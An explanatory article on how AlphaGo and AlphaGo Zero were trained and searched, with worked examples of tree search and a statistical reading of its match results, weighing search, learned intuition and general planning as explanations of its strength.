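# AlphaGo's self-play training and what it shows about long-range planning

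## Why Go was hard, and three explanations of AlphaGo's strength

DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company that Google owns, built the computer program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, by four games to one. Five months earlier, a previous version had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. Researchers call these versions AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Fan. Their successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game in 2017 by playing against itself, without using any human games. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

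The matches showed that a program could beat the best human players, and researchers have given roughly three explanations for AlphaGo's strength. The first is that it searched through possible continuations before each move. The second is that training had stored good judgement in its neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers that training tunes on examples. The third is that it had acquired some general capacity to plan far ahead. Which explanation is right affects what to expect of the same methods outside Go.

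### The game and its size

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black goes first, and stones don't move once placed. A stone, or a connected group of one colour, is captured and removed when the opponent has filled every intersection next to it, not counting diagonals. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. To offset Black's advantage from going first, White receives extra points, 7.5 under the rules AlphaGo played by, and the half point prevents ties. The game ends when both players pass in succession or one resigns.

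The rules of Go are short, but the best move in a local fight may not be the best for the whole board. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt a program like AlphaGo from scratch, points out in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* that a player can give up stones in one place to win more elsewhere.

Go has *perfect information*, meaning that both players see the entire state of the game at all times, and it involves no chance. In principle, then, a computer could find the best move by following every possible continuation to its end and working backwards. If a game offers *b* legal moves per position (its breadth) and lasts *d* moves (its depth), there are about *b*^*d* continuations. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), by the DeepMind team behind AlphaGo, gives a breadth of about 35 and a depth of about 80 for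 chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. These figures imply roughly 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go. A machine that checked a billion billion sequences every second for the present age of the universe would get through fewer than 10^36.

Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so there are far fewer distinct positions than sequences. According to the philosopher Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, there are still about 10^170 positions, compared with some 10^80 atoms in the known universe, so nobody can store the right move for each one.

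Full search is also infeasible in chess, yet a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Chess programs looked a limited number of moves ahead and then estimated who stood better with a formula written by human experts. Nobody managed to write such a formula for Go. The best Go programs before AlphaGo estimated a position by playing many quick games from it to the end and averaging the results, and they reached the level of strong amateurs. Silver and colleagues describe two ways to shrink the search tree. A program can reduce the tree's depth by stopping early, if it has a good estimate of who is winning, and its breadth by considering only promising moves.

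### Policy, value and a reward that comes only at the end

Those two aids have technical names. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each legal move in a position, the probability that the player makes it. A *value* is the final result a player can expect from a position, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). A value always depends on who does the playing, since a professional may win easily from a position that a beginner would lose. Written out, the value of position *s* under a policy *p* is

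*v*^*p*(*s*) = the average final result when both players choose their moves by *p* from *s* onwards,

as seen by the player whose turn it is in *s*.

Go is also a *zero-sum* game: whatever one player gains, the other loses. A position worth +0.4 to one player is worth −0.4 to the opponent. Together with perfect information and the absence of chance, this gives every position a single *optimal value*, *v**, which is the result if neither player ever makes a mistake. It follows from a recursion:

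*v**(*s*) = the result, if the game is over in *s*;

*v**(*s*) = the maximum, over all legal moves *a*, of −*v**(*f*(*s*, *a*)), otherwise.

Here *f*(*s*, *a*) is the position reached by playing move *a* in *s*. The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent, and what is good for one player is bad for the other.

An estimate that averages over weak play can hide a refutation that perfect play would find. Suppose Black can play A or B, and White then has two replies, each of which ends the game. After A, one reply wins for White and the other loses. After B, both replies lose for White. A perfect player would answer A with the winning reply, so A is worth +1 to White and −1 to Black. B is worth +1 to Black, so it is Black's best move, and the optimal value of the position before Black moves is also +1. If White picked replies at random, A would be worth 0 on average, so it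 would look even although it loses to perfect play.

The recursion depends heavily on perfect information. Noam Brown, who co-created the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, explains in *Noam Brown*, a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, that a bluff works well for someone who rarely bluffs and badly for someone who always does. The value of a poker move depends on how often the player makes it, so a program cannot simply pass fixed values back up the tree.

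For a program that has to learn, the harder difficulty is *delayed reward*. In Go the reward is zero on every move until the last, so a game of 150 moves produces a single +1 or −1 as feedback on all 150 choices. Suppose Black plays 75 moves, nearly all of them sound, but loses because of a mistake on move 61. The result doesn't show that move 61 was the cause. The problem of working out which earlier decisions caused a delayed result is called *credit assignment*. One crude solution, which DeepMind used in one stage of AlphaGo's training, is to make every move of the winner a little more likely in future and every move of the loser a little less likely. This wrongly discourages good moves in lost games, and the learner needs a great many games for such errors to average out.

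A program that knew the optimal value of every position could identify a mistake as any move that turned a won position into a lost one. But a program has to learn these values from game results, which come only at the end. Jang notes that a network trained on many games should rate a nearly empty board as about even, because each side wins about half of the games that start that way. Its estimate becomes informative only as the board fills.

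### How researchers measure strength

Much of the evidence about AlphaGo takes the form of differences in *Elo rating*, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts their results. If the gap is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score (a win counts 1, a loss 0) is

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

The Elo formula gives players with equal ratings a 1/2 chance of winning. A player rated 200 points higher has a chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. Silver and colleagues equate a 230-point advantage with a 79% chance of winning, which matches the formula, and with roughly one amateur *dan*, a step on Go's amateur ranking scale. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so an 800-point favourite should lose about one game in a hundred.

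Only the differences between ratings on this scale are meaningful. The ratings also summarise results against a particular set of opponents, and two programs with quite different abilities could have the same rating.

### Three explanations

AlphaGo chose its moves with a *Monte Carlo tree search*, a procedure that grows a tree of possible continuations step by step and explores the promising ones more. The search explanation is that this procedure is the main source of AlphaGo's strength. Brown has probably done more than anyone to promote that view. In *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Brown (2024) credited search and planning with a key role in the breakthroughs in poker, Go and the negotiation game Diplomacy.

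Noam Brown's belief in the importance of search during play comes largely from poker. In 2015 his team's program worked out a strategy in advance, played it almost instantly, and lost to professionals, who sometimes thought for minutes about a hard decision. The team then added search during play. Brown told the Lex Fridman Podcast that this helped far more than enlarging the precomputed strategy had, and the next version won in 2017. He thinks the same holds for Go. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he says that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and would have been noticeably worse than top humans if it had had to move immediately.

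In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown says that a system needs a certain level of instinctive ability before extra thinking, such as search, helps. He gives the example of a pigeon, which wouldn't become good at chess with any amount of thinking time.

The psychologist Gary Marcus holds a related view. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he objects to DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero as having learned from a blank slate. He points out that programmers built in the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board, a way of exploiting its symmetries, and network layers that recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had no tree search and no built-in rules. Marcus assumes that the Atari program could not have mastered Go, and infers that AlphaGo's superiority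 comes partly from the extra structure. The assumption is plausible, but he had no experiment to support it. Search is also only one of the ingredients on his list, so his argument supports Brown's view in part at most.

The rival intuition explanation attributes AlphaGo's strength to its networks. Silver and colleagues report that in its match with Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov. They write that it compensated by selecting positions more intelligently and evaluating them more precisely, an approach "perhaps closer to how humans play". Since AlphaGo did search, this is best read as meaning that learned judgement made a much smaller search sufficient.

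Jang goes further. Strong human players resign dozens of moves before the end because they can see at a glance that the game is lost, and he takes this as a hint that a network can compress the results of a vast number of imagined games into one quick calculation. During training, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast, the network takes over the work that heavy hardware did in AlphaGo's matches, though more search still adds something. Brown, by contrast, emphasized in 2022 that seven years after AlphaGo, nobody had built a network that was superhuman at Go without search.

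Another explanation is that AlphaGo's play shows a general ability to pursue distant goals. Its supporters' favourite example is the 37th move of the second game against Lee Sedol, which commentators at first took for a mistake. In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the match's tenth anniversary, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. He calls this "incredible foresight" and expects AlphaGo's search and planning techniques to be critical for artificial general intelligence. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page also traces the look-ahead and planning of current systems to the program. These statements are mostly about techniques that engineers can reuse, but enthusiasts tend to move from them to the further claim that the trained program itself had a general ability to plan.

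Halina accepts that AlphaGo plans but denies that its planning is general. She applies standards that psychologists use for insight in animals, for instance when a raven pulls up food on a string at the first attempt. One standard is mental scenario building, which means trying out actions in the head before acting. Halina thinks AlphaGo's tree search meets it, because the program can consider a move without committing to it, explores moves beyond those its training recommends, and can drop a candidate that turns out badly in simulation. She thinks AlphaGo fails the other standard, an understanding that applies across domains. Its networks are built for a 19 by 19 board and one set of rules. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who holds all four corners, and a Korean variant attaches a wager to the margin of victory. She argues that people adapt to such changes without much trouble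 but AlphaGo could not.

### What would count against each

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit search | Strength drops steeply without search and keeps rising as the program searches more | A network that beats the best professionals with no search, or extra search that adds almost nothing |
| Learned intuition | The network's own preferred move is already strong, and a better network helps at a fixed amount of search | A network that plays poorly on its own, or a program whose strength barely depends on the quality of its network |
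| General long-range planning | Skill survives changes of rules, board or task with little retraining, and holds up in unfamiliar positions | Failure on small variants of Go, or defeat by a simple plan that modest look-ahead would expose |

These tests are less conclusive than they look in the table. Search and judgement may depend on each other so heavily that removing either would ruin the program without showing which had contributed more. A better measure is how much extra search it takes to match a given improvement in the network.

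AlphaGo Zero's network learned by imitating the output of its own search, so even if it plays well without searching during a game, it may owe its skill to the enormous amount of search done in training. Its strength would then be evidence against the importance of search during play, but not during training. A network with many layers may also work out the consequences of moves internally. In that case, playing strength alone could not distinguish look-ahead from stored judgement, and researchers would have to examine the network's internals.

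The difficulty with the planning explanation is the word "general". AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm, but DeepMind trained it afresh for each game. Halina reads this as showing that the method is general, since nothing the program learned in one game carried over to another. Marcus, writing in 2018, expected even the method to become less effective as problems moved away from two-player games with perfect information and no chance. Brown, though a strong believer in search, said in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that the ways of using extra computation in poker and Go had always been "relatively domain specific". Success with AlphaGo's methods in a new field would therefore be evidence that the methods are general, but evidence that the program is general would require the same trained system to cope with the new field.

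## How AlphaGo was trained and how it chose a move

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Fan's networks with almost no search. The program searched only when it played a match. Two years later, AlphaGo Zero searched before every move of every training game. AlphaGo Fan's networks therefore learned from human games and from trial and error, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network learned largely from its own searches.

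### Learning from human games

The first component was a policy network with 13 layers. A layer is one stage of calculation, and its output depends on adjustable numbers called *weights*. The network took in the board as 48 grids of 19 by 19 numbers and put out a probability for every legal move. Some grids recorded where the stones were and how recently the players had placed them. Others held facts that follow from the rules, such as the number of empty points next to a group. Two grids marked whether a *ladder*, a chase that can run across the whole board, would succeed. The program filled these in by following each chase to its end, so the training data included a little look-ahead.

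Silver and colleagues used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server, an online playing site, by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. They kept the first million positions for testing. For each of the others, training shifted the weights slightly so that the human player's actual move became more probable:

change in weights ∝ ∂ log *p*(*a* | *s*) / ∂σ

Here *p*(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gives to move *a* in position *s*, and σ stands for its weights. The right-hand side is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises log *p* fastest. Training this network took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

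On the test positions, the best network picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. It averaged its predictions over the eight rotations and reflections of the board and needed 55 milliseconds per position, which was too slow for matches. AlphaGo used a smaller version that scored 55.4% in under 5 milliseconds. When DeepMind put the slower network into AlphaGo's search, the program won only 5% of its games against AlphaGo with the smaller network.

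DeepMind also trained a much cruder policy for *rollouts*, the quick playouts to the end of the game that earlier Go programs had relied on. It used only small local patterns of stones and matched human moves 24.2% of the time, but it picked a move in 2 microseconds, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network.

### Trial and error against earlier versions

A network that imitates strong amateurs will also imitate their mistakes, and predicting a move is a different goal from winning. In the second stage DeepMind made a copy of the policy network and improved it through self-play. The method, *policy gradient* learning, uses nearly the same formula as before, with the result of the game as a multiplier:

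change in weights ∝ *z* · ∂ log *p*(*a* | *s*) / ∂ρ

The copy's weights are ρ, and *z* is +1 if the player who made the move won and −1 if that player lost. This is the crude credit assignment described earlier, in which all of a player's moves share the credit or blame for the result.

In each batch of games, the network played an earlier version of itself drawn at random from a pool, because a network that plays only its latest version may learn tricks that work only against that opponent. DeepMind added the current version to the pool after every 500 batches. The training ran for a day on 50 GPUs and covered 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the network it had started from.

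Giving all moves the same credit is wasteful. Once DeepMind had a value network, it ran this stage again with *z* − *v*(*s*) in place of *z*, where *v*(*s*) is the value network's estimate for the position before the move. In the earlier example, Black lost because of a mistake on move 61. If the value network rated Black's positions at +0.5 up to that move and at −0.8 afterwards, the multiplier is −1.5 for every Black move up to and including the mistake, and −0.2 for the ones after it. The later moves get much less blame because Black was already losing, but the sound moves before move 61 still get as much as the mistake. Silver and colleagues report that the change improved performance slightly.

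### Why the value network needed 30 million games

The value network, trained last, had a similar structure but output a single number, its estimate of the game's result. Training reduced the squared difference between this estimate and the actual result, (*z* − *v*)².

DeepMind first tried to train the value network on complete human games, and this failed. The KGS collection has about 184 positions per game, but neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and all the positions in a game share one result. A network with millions of weights can lower its error by memorising games and their winners, without learning to judge positions. The value network's average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on games it had not seen.

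The remedy was to take only one position from each game, which required as many games as positions. DeepMind generated more than 30 million games by self-play, each in three phases:

1. The program drew a random number *U* between 1 and 450, and the network that imitated human players made the first *U* − 1 moves.
2. The program played move *U* completely at random among the legal moves.
3. The stronger network from the self-play stage played both sides to the end, and the program stored the position right after the random move together with the final result.

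The first two phases provide varied positions, including ones that good players would rarely reach. The result attached to the stored position is still a fair sample of what the stronger network achieves from there, because that network makes all the later moves.

On this data the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on the test set. The training error was higher than before, as expected when memorising no longer helps, and the two figures were almost equal. DeepMind also compared the value network with having the strong policy network play a position out many times and averaging the results. A single evaluation by the value network came close to the same accuracy with 15,000 times less computation. This partly supports the intuition explanation, since the network had compressed the outcomes of many simulated games into one calculation. But it had learned the value of a position when the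 strong policy network plays both sides, and that network's play was well short of perfect.

### How AlphaGo Fan searched

During a match, AlphaGo Fan combined its networks with Monte Carlo tree search. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls how strange this kind of search looked to game researchers when it appeared in 2006. They were used to programs that tried every move, because a move that looks harmless can begin an attack many moves deep. The new method sampled moves and deliberately skipped some, and it worked much better in Go.

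The search keeps a tree in memory. The current position is the root, and each branch is a move leading to another position. For every move *a* in a position *s*, the program stores the prior *P*(*s*, *a*), the visit count *N*(*s*, *a*) (the number of simulations that have gone through the move), and *Q*(*s*, *a*), the average evaluation from those simulations. Each simulation has four steps.

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the program repeatedly picks the move with the highest score, until it reaches the edge of the tree. The score is *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(total visits) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)), where the total covers all the moves in that position.
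2. *Expansion.* The program may add the position at the edge to the tree. The policy network then looks at it once and supplies priors for the moves that follow.
3. *Evaluation.* The program estimates who is winning there, using both the value network and one rollout.
4. *Backup.* The program passes this estimate back up the path. Each move on the path gets one more visit and an updated average, with the sign set to suit the player who made the move.

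The first part of the selection score favours moves that have done well so far, and the second is a bonus for moves with a high prior probability from the policy network and few visits. The bonus shrinks as a move collects visits and grows slowly as the search visits other moves, so it eventually tries even an unpromising move if its prior isn't zero. The constant *c* sets the weight of the bonus, and DeepMind used *c* = 5 against Fan Hui. The priors decide almost everything early in the search, but average results dominate after enough simulations.

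AlphaGo Fan gave the value network and the rollout equal weight. If the value network estimated a position at +0.2 and the rollout ended in a loss, the evaluation was 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4. A single rollout is unreliable, but the errors tend to average out over thousands of simulations. To save time, the program expanded a position only after about 40 simulations had passed through it. Forty searches ran in parallel on the same tree, and each temporarily recorded a few fictitious losses along its path so that the others would explore elsewhere.

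After the search, AlphaGo Fan played the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues preferred this to the move with the highest average evaluation because a few lucky evaluations can inflate an average, while a move gets many visits only by scoring well repeatedly. If the two criteria gave different moves, the program searched for longer. It kept the relevant part of the tree for its next turn, searched during the opponent's turn, and resigned when even its best move had an average below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

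The priors came from the network that imitated humans because it worked better inside the search, although the self-play network was the better player. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players choose a varied range of promising moves, whereas self-play had concentrated the other network on a single best move. The value network, however, worked better when trained on the self-play network's games. The best player and the best guide for a search can therefore be different networks, which makes it harder to say how much "judgement" a program has stored.

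The search also averages its simulation results, so it can hide a refutation for a while, as in the earlier example of a move that only looked even. If nine simulations through a move return +0.5 and the tenth finds a refutation at −1, the average is still +0.35, and the program needs more simulations through that reply before the move looks bad. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) nevertheless argue in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that averaging suits neural networks, because errors in a network's estimates tend to cancel over a large tree. They contrast this with a search that always takes the best-looking line, which passes the largest error straight up to the root.

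### AlphaGo Lee brings search into training

DeepMind kept most of this design for the match with Lee Sedol. The main change was in the games used to train the value network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, that these were now fast games played by AlphaGo itself instead of by the policy network alone. The team repeated the procedure several times, using each improved value network in AlphaGo to play the games that trained the next one. They describe this as a first step towards AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Lee's networks were also larger, with 12 layers of 256 pattern detectors each, and were trained for longer. It ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks.

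### AlphaGo Zero's loop

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and used one network, whereas AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee used two. The network takes in the stones in the current position and in the seven positions before it, along with the colour of the player to move. It outputs a probability for every move, written **p**, and a value *v*.

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the training as a cycle. The network and the search together play games, the games are used to improve the network, and the improved network makes the next round of games slightly stronger. At each position in a training game, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Its selection rule was almost identical to AlphaGo Fan's, but the rest of the search was simpler. Each simulation added its new position to the tree immediately, and the network evaluated that position without a rollout.

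The 1,600 simulations left a visit count for each possible move. Dividing the counts by their total gave a set of probabilities, π, which the network later learned to predict. During the first 30 moves of a game, the program drew its move at random according to π, which kept the games varied. After that, it always played the most visited move.

At the end of the game the program stored each position together with its π and with the result *z*, as seen by the player to move. Training then adjusted the weights θ to reduce

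*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − π · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the value error described earlier. A position with *v* = 0.2 in a game that the player went on to win contributes (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, and adds up the products. With the minus sign, it is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. The third term is a mild penalty on large weights, which discourages memorising. Its constant *c* is 0.0001 and is unrelated to the *c* in the selection rule.

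The result *z* appears only in the first term, so a move becomes less probable only if the search gave it fewer visits than the network had predicted. In AlphaGo Fan's self-play stage, by contrast, a move became less probable because the game was lost.

A program that learns only from its own games can get stuck if it never tries a good move that it underrates. DeepMind therefore added *Dirichlet noise*, which is a random division of a total of 1 among the moves, to the priors at the root:

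prior used = 0.75 × network's probability + 0.25 × noise

With DeepMind's setting, most of the noise falls on a few moves in each search. The search gives those moves extra simulations and soon abandons any move that turns out badly.

After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, with each side running 1,600 simulations per move. It took over generating the training games only if it won more than 220 games (55%). A network of equal strength would pass this test by luck about one time in fifty. The best network generated games in rounds of 25,000, and training drew positions from the latest 500,000 games. AlphaZero later dropped the test. It continuously updated a single network and used the latest weights for self-play, with 800 simulations per move.

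DeepMind stored every position of every game, returning to the kind of data that had led the first value network to memorise results. This time the combined network also had to predict the search's probabilities from the same internal features, which is hard to do by memorising results. Self-play also kept producing new games. In the shorter run, training sampled about 1.4 billion positions from 4.9 million games, or roughly 290 per game, so the network would have seen a typical position only once or twice. When DeepMind trained the same type of network on the fixed collection of human games for comparison, it still had to cut the weight of the value error to a hundredth to prevent memorising.

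The 4.9 million games took three days. The network had 20 *residual blocks*, groups of layers whose output is added to their input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. A second run with 40 blocks lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. At 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, even the shorter run used more than a trillion simulations. Playing its 4.9 million games one after another on one machine, at 0.4 seconds per move, would have taken about nine years.

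The method now takes much less compute. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess program trained from random weights in 2.5 days on one computer with eight GPUs. It learned from 3.25 million games and an estimated 100 billion simulations. The training loop still closely resembles AlphaGo Zero's, with some additions. For example, about half the games start from saved positions where the search had left interesting alternatives unexplored.

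AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals online in January 2017, used the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero. But its training started from human games, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's rollouts and hand-designed inputs.

| | AlphaGo Fan | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Human games | Human games | Human games | Random weights |
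| Self-play games behind the value estimates | Policy network alone, no search | Fast games by the full program | Full program with search | Full program with search |
| Networks | Two | Two, larger | One | One |
| Rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hand-designed inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware in play | 176 GPUs | 48 TPUs | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |

### Ten simulations by hand

This example shows how a search can overturn the network's first choice. Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, suppose every simulation through A returns 0.1, through B 0.5, and through C −0.2. Let *c* = 1, and let *Q* be 0 for a move without visits. At the start all three scores are 0, and the tie goes to the move with the highest prior, A.

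| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Chosen | Visits afterwards (A, B, C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.383 | 0.424 | 0.141 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.446 | 0.760 | 0.173 | B | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.200 | B | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.547 | 0.668 | 0.224 | B | 2, 4, 0 |
| 7 | 0.590 | 0.647 | 0.245 | B | 2, 5, 0 |
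| 8 | 0.629 | 0.632 | 0.265 | B | 2, 6, 0 |
| 9 | 0.666 | 0.621 | 0.283 | A | 3, 6, 0 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.629 | 0.300 | B | 3, 7, 0 |

On the third simulation, for instance, A has two visits, so its score is 0.1 + 0.6 × √2 / 3 = 0.383. B has none, so its score is 0 + 0.3 × √2 / 1 = 0.424. The search tries B, gets a value of 0.5, and keeps choosing B through the eighth simulation. By the ninth, A's bonus has grown enough that the search returns to A.

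The final visit counts are 3, 7 and 0, so the training target is 0.3, 0.7 and 0. The network had given A twice the probability of B, but the search visited B more than twice as often as A. The policy term of the loss measures how far the network's probabilities are from the target. With the original probabilities it is −(0.3 × log 0.6 + 0.7 × log 0.3), or about 1.00. If the network matched the target exactly, it would be about 0.61. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, so the search will start with a better guess the next time a similar position comes up.

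Move C gets no visits here, although its score is rising. If the search continued under the same rules, C would get its first visit on the 33rd simulation. A short search can therefore miss a good move that the network badly underrates. The Dirichlet noise is meant to reduce that risk.

In a real search, the returned value varies between simulations because each further simulation through a move looks deeper into the replies. In Braun's example, a network rates a move highly because it wins a pawn. The search then finds a dangerous reply, the move's average value falls, and visits shift to a safer alternative. The visit counts therefore reflect consequences that the network's first estimate missed.

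### How the method shortens the delay

AlphaGo Zero still gets its only reward at the end of the game, but two features of its design make this less of a problem. The first is that the network's value estimates stand in for the distant result. On move 20 the end of the game may be well over a hundred moves away, too far for any search to reach. The search follows promising lines for some distance and then relies on the network's estimate. It only has to reach positions that the network can judge more accurately than the current one.

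The estimates have to come from finished games, and they become accurate for late positions first. As Eric Jang explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast, searches from somewhat earlier positions can reach late positions that the network already evaluates well, and over many games the good estimates spread to the middle of the game. AlphaGo can therefore choose a move that helps it a hundred moves later without searching that far ahead, if the network has learned that positions like the ones the move leads to tend to win. AlphaGo could have chosen move 37 against Lee Sedol, which Hassabis offers as an example of foresight, with a much shorter search than his remark suggests.

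However, a game of 150 moves yields 150 sets of search probabilities but only one independent result. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), this imbalance can slow value learning and so make the search less able to improve the policy.

A value network can also be trained without waiting for the game's result. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained one on targets that look a single move ahead. The target for a position is the best value that any legal move leads to, according to the network's current estimates. They tested this mainly on games small enough for a computer to solve exactly, including Connect Four and the connection game Hex on a 7 by 7 board. The resulting values were more accurate than those of their version of AlphaZero and took much less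 computation to train. Their work on Go is preliminary and uses a 9 by 9 board, so it doesn't show that DeepMind could have trained without search. The results do suggest that learning good values and choosing good moves are partly separate problems, because a tree search still helped turn the values into strong decisions.

The second feature is that the search gives every move its own label. The target π for move 20 is ready as soon as the search on move 20 finishes, and it doesn't depend on who wins. Jang considers this the main advantage over policy gradient learning. Even in a lost game, the network gets a suggestion for a better move at each turn, so training doesn't require working out which of 75 moves lost the game.

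These labels are reliable only if the network's values are accurate. If the network in the worked example had been wrong about which of A and B was better, the search would still have put 70% of the visits on B, and training would have made the network worse. Jang describes how this can happen in practice. If the programs always resign lost games early, positions near the end of a game disappear from the training data. The network then loses its ability to evaluate them accurately, and its errors spread through the search into the labels. His remedy is to play some games to the end regardless. DeepMind did so in 10% of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, to check that the program wasn't resigning games it could have won.

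## What the match results show

Between October 2015 and May 2017, AlphaGo played 78 published one-on-one games against strong human players and lost three, two to Fan Hui and one to Lee Sedol.

The match with Fan Hui ran from 5 to 9 October 2015, with one formal and one informal game each day. In the formal games, each side had an hour of thinking time followed by three *byo-yomi* periods of 30 seconds. Once the hour ran out, a player had to make each move within 30 seconds or use up a period. The informal games had only the three periods. Silver and colleagues report that Fan Hui chose these conditions and that both sides agreed to count only the formal games. Toby Manning, the British Go Association's treasurer, was the independent referee, according to the British Go Journal's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016). AlphaGo Fan ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176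 GPUs. It won the formal games 5–0, the first by 2.5 points and the rest by resignation, but the informal games only 3–2.

AlphaGo's two losses to Fan Hui both came in the informal games, which had a shorter time limit, but this doesn't show that AlphaGo suffered from having less time to search. Fan Hui had less time too, and the difference between the formal and informal results could easily be luck. If AlphaGo lost two of the ten games and the time limit made no difference, both losses would fall among the informal games 22% of the time.

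*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) sets out the conditions for the match with Lee Sedol in Seoul. Each player had two hours plus three periods of 60 seconds, and the prize was a million dollars. AlphaGo Lee, running on 48 TPUs, won on 9, 10 and 12 March 2016, lost on the 13th and won again on the 15th. All five games ended in resignation.

AlphaGo Master then played 60 fast games on two online Go servers between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, and won them all. A catalogue of AlphaGo's games hosted by CWI, a Dutch research institute, lists 45 wins by resignation, 14 on points and one on time. Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, lost three of these games. He lost another three at a summit in Wuzhen in May 2017, the first by half a point. A team of five leading professionals also lost to AlphaGo there.

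AlphaGo's training rewarded winning and counted a win by half a point as much as a win by thirty, so the half-point margin against Ke Jie doesn't mean that he came close to winning. Near the end of the team game, the professionals tried a trick that might have gained them a point or two. AlphaGo gave away much more than that and still won easily.

AlphaGo retired from competition after Wuzhen, so AlphaGo Zero's published results are all against other programs. After three days of training, it played the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the Seoul time limits, and won 100–0 using 4 TPUs to its opponent's 48. A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, with two hours per side and 4 TPUs each.

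### What such samples support

A match is a small sample of games, so its score gives only a rough estimate of the underlying win rate. The 95% confidence intervals below give the range of win rates that fit each score. Each interval excludes any win rate that would produce a score at least as extreme, in the same direction, less than 2.5% of the time.

A player who wins 28% of games has about a 2.5% chance of winning at least four out of five, and a player who wins 99.5% of games has about the same chance of losing at least one of five. AlphaGo's 4–1 score is therefore consistent with any win rate from about 28% to 99.5%. For *n* straight wins, only the lower limit matters. It is the win rate *p* for which *p*^*n* = 0.025, which is about 94% for 60 games.

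| Opponent | AlphaGo version | Score | 95% interval for the win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fan Hui, formal games | AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 | 48–100% |
| Fan Hui, informal games | AlphaGo Fan | 3–2 | 15–95% |
| Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 | 28–99% |
| Various players online | AlphaGo Master | 60–0 | 94–100% |
| Ke Jie in Wuzhen | AlphaGo Master | 3–0 | 29–100% |
| AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 100–0 | 96–100% |
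| AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 89–11 | 81–94% |

On the Elo scale, the interval for the Lee Sedol match places AlphaGo anywhere from about 160 points weaker than Lee to more than 900 points stronger. If two players were equal, a given one would win 4–1 or 5–0 in 19% of five-game matches. The match made it likely that AlphaGo was the better player, but five games were too few to establish it. Rankings based on so few games are also unstable. *GoRatings*, an unofficial world ranking, placed AlphaGo fourth after the fourth game and second after the fifth, as the computer scientist Ken Regan notes in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016).

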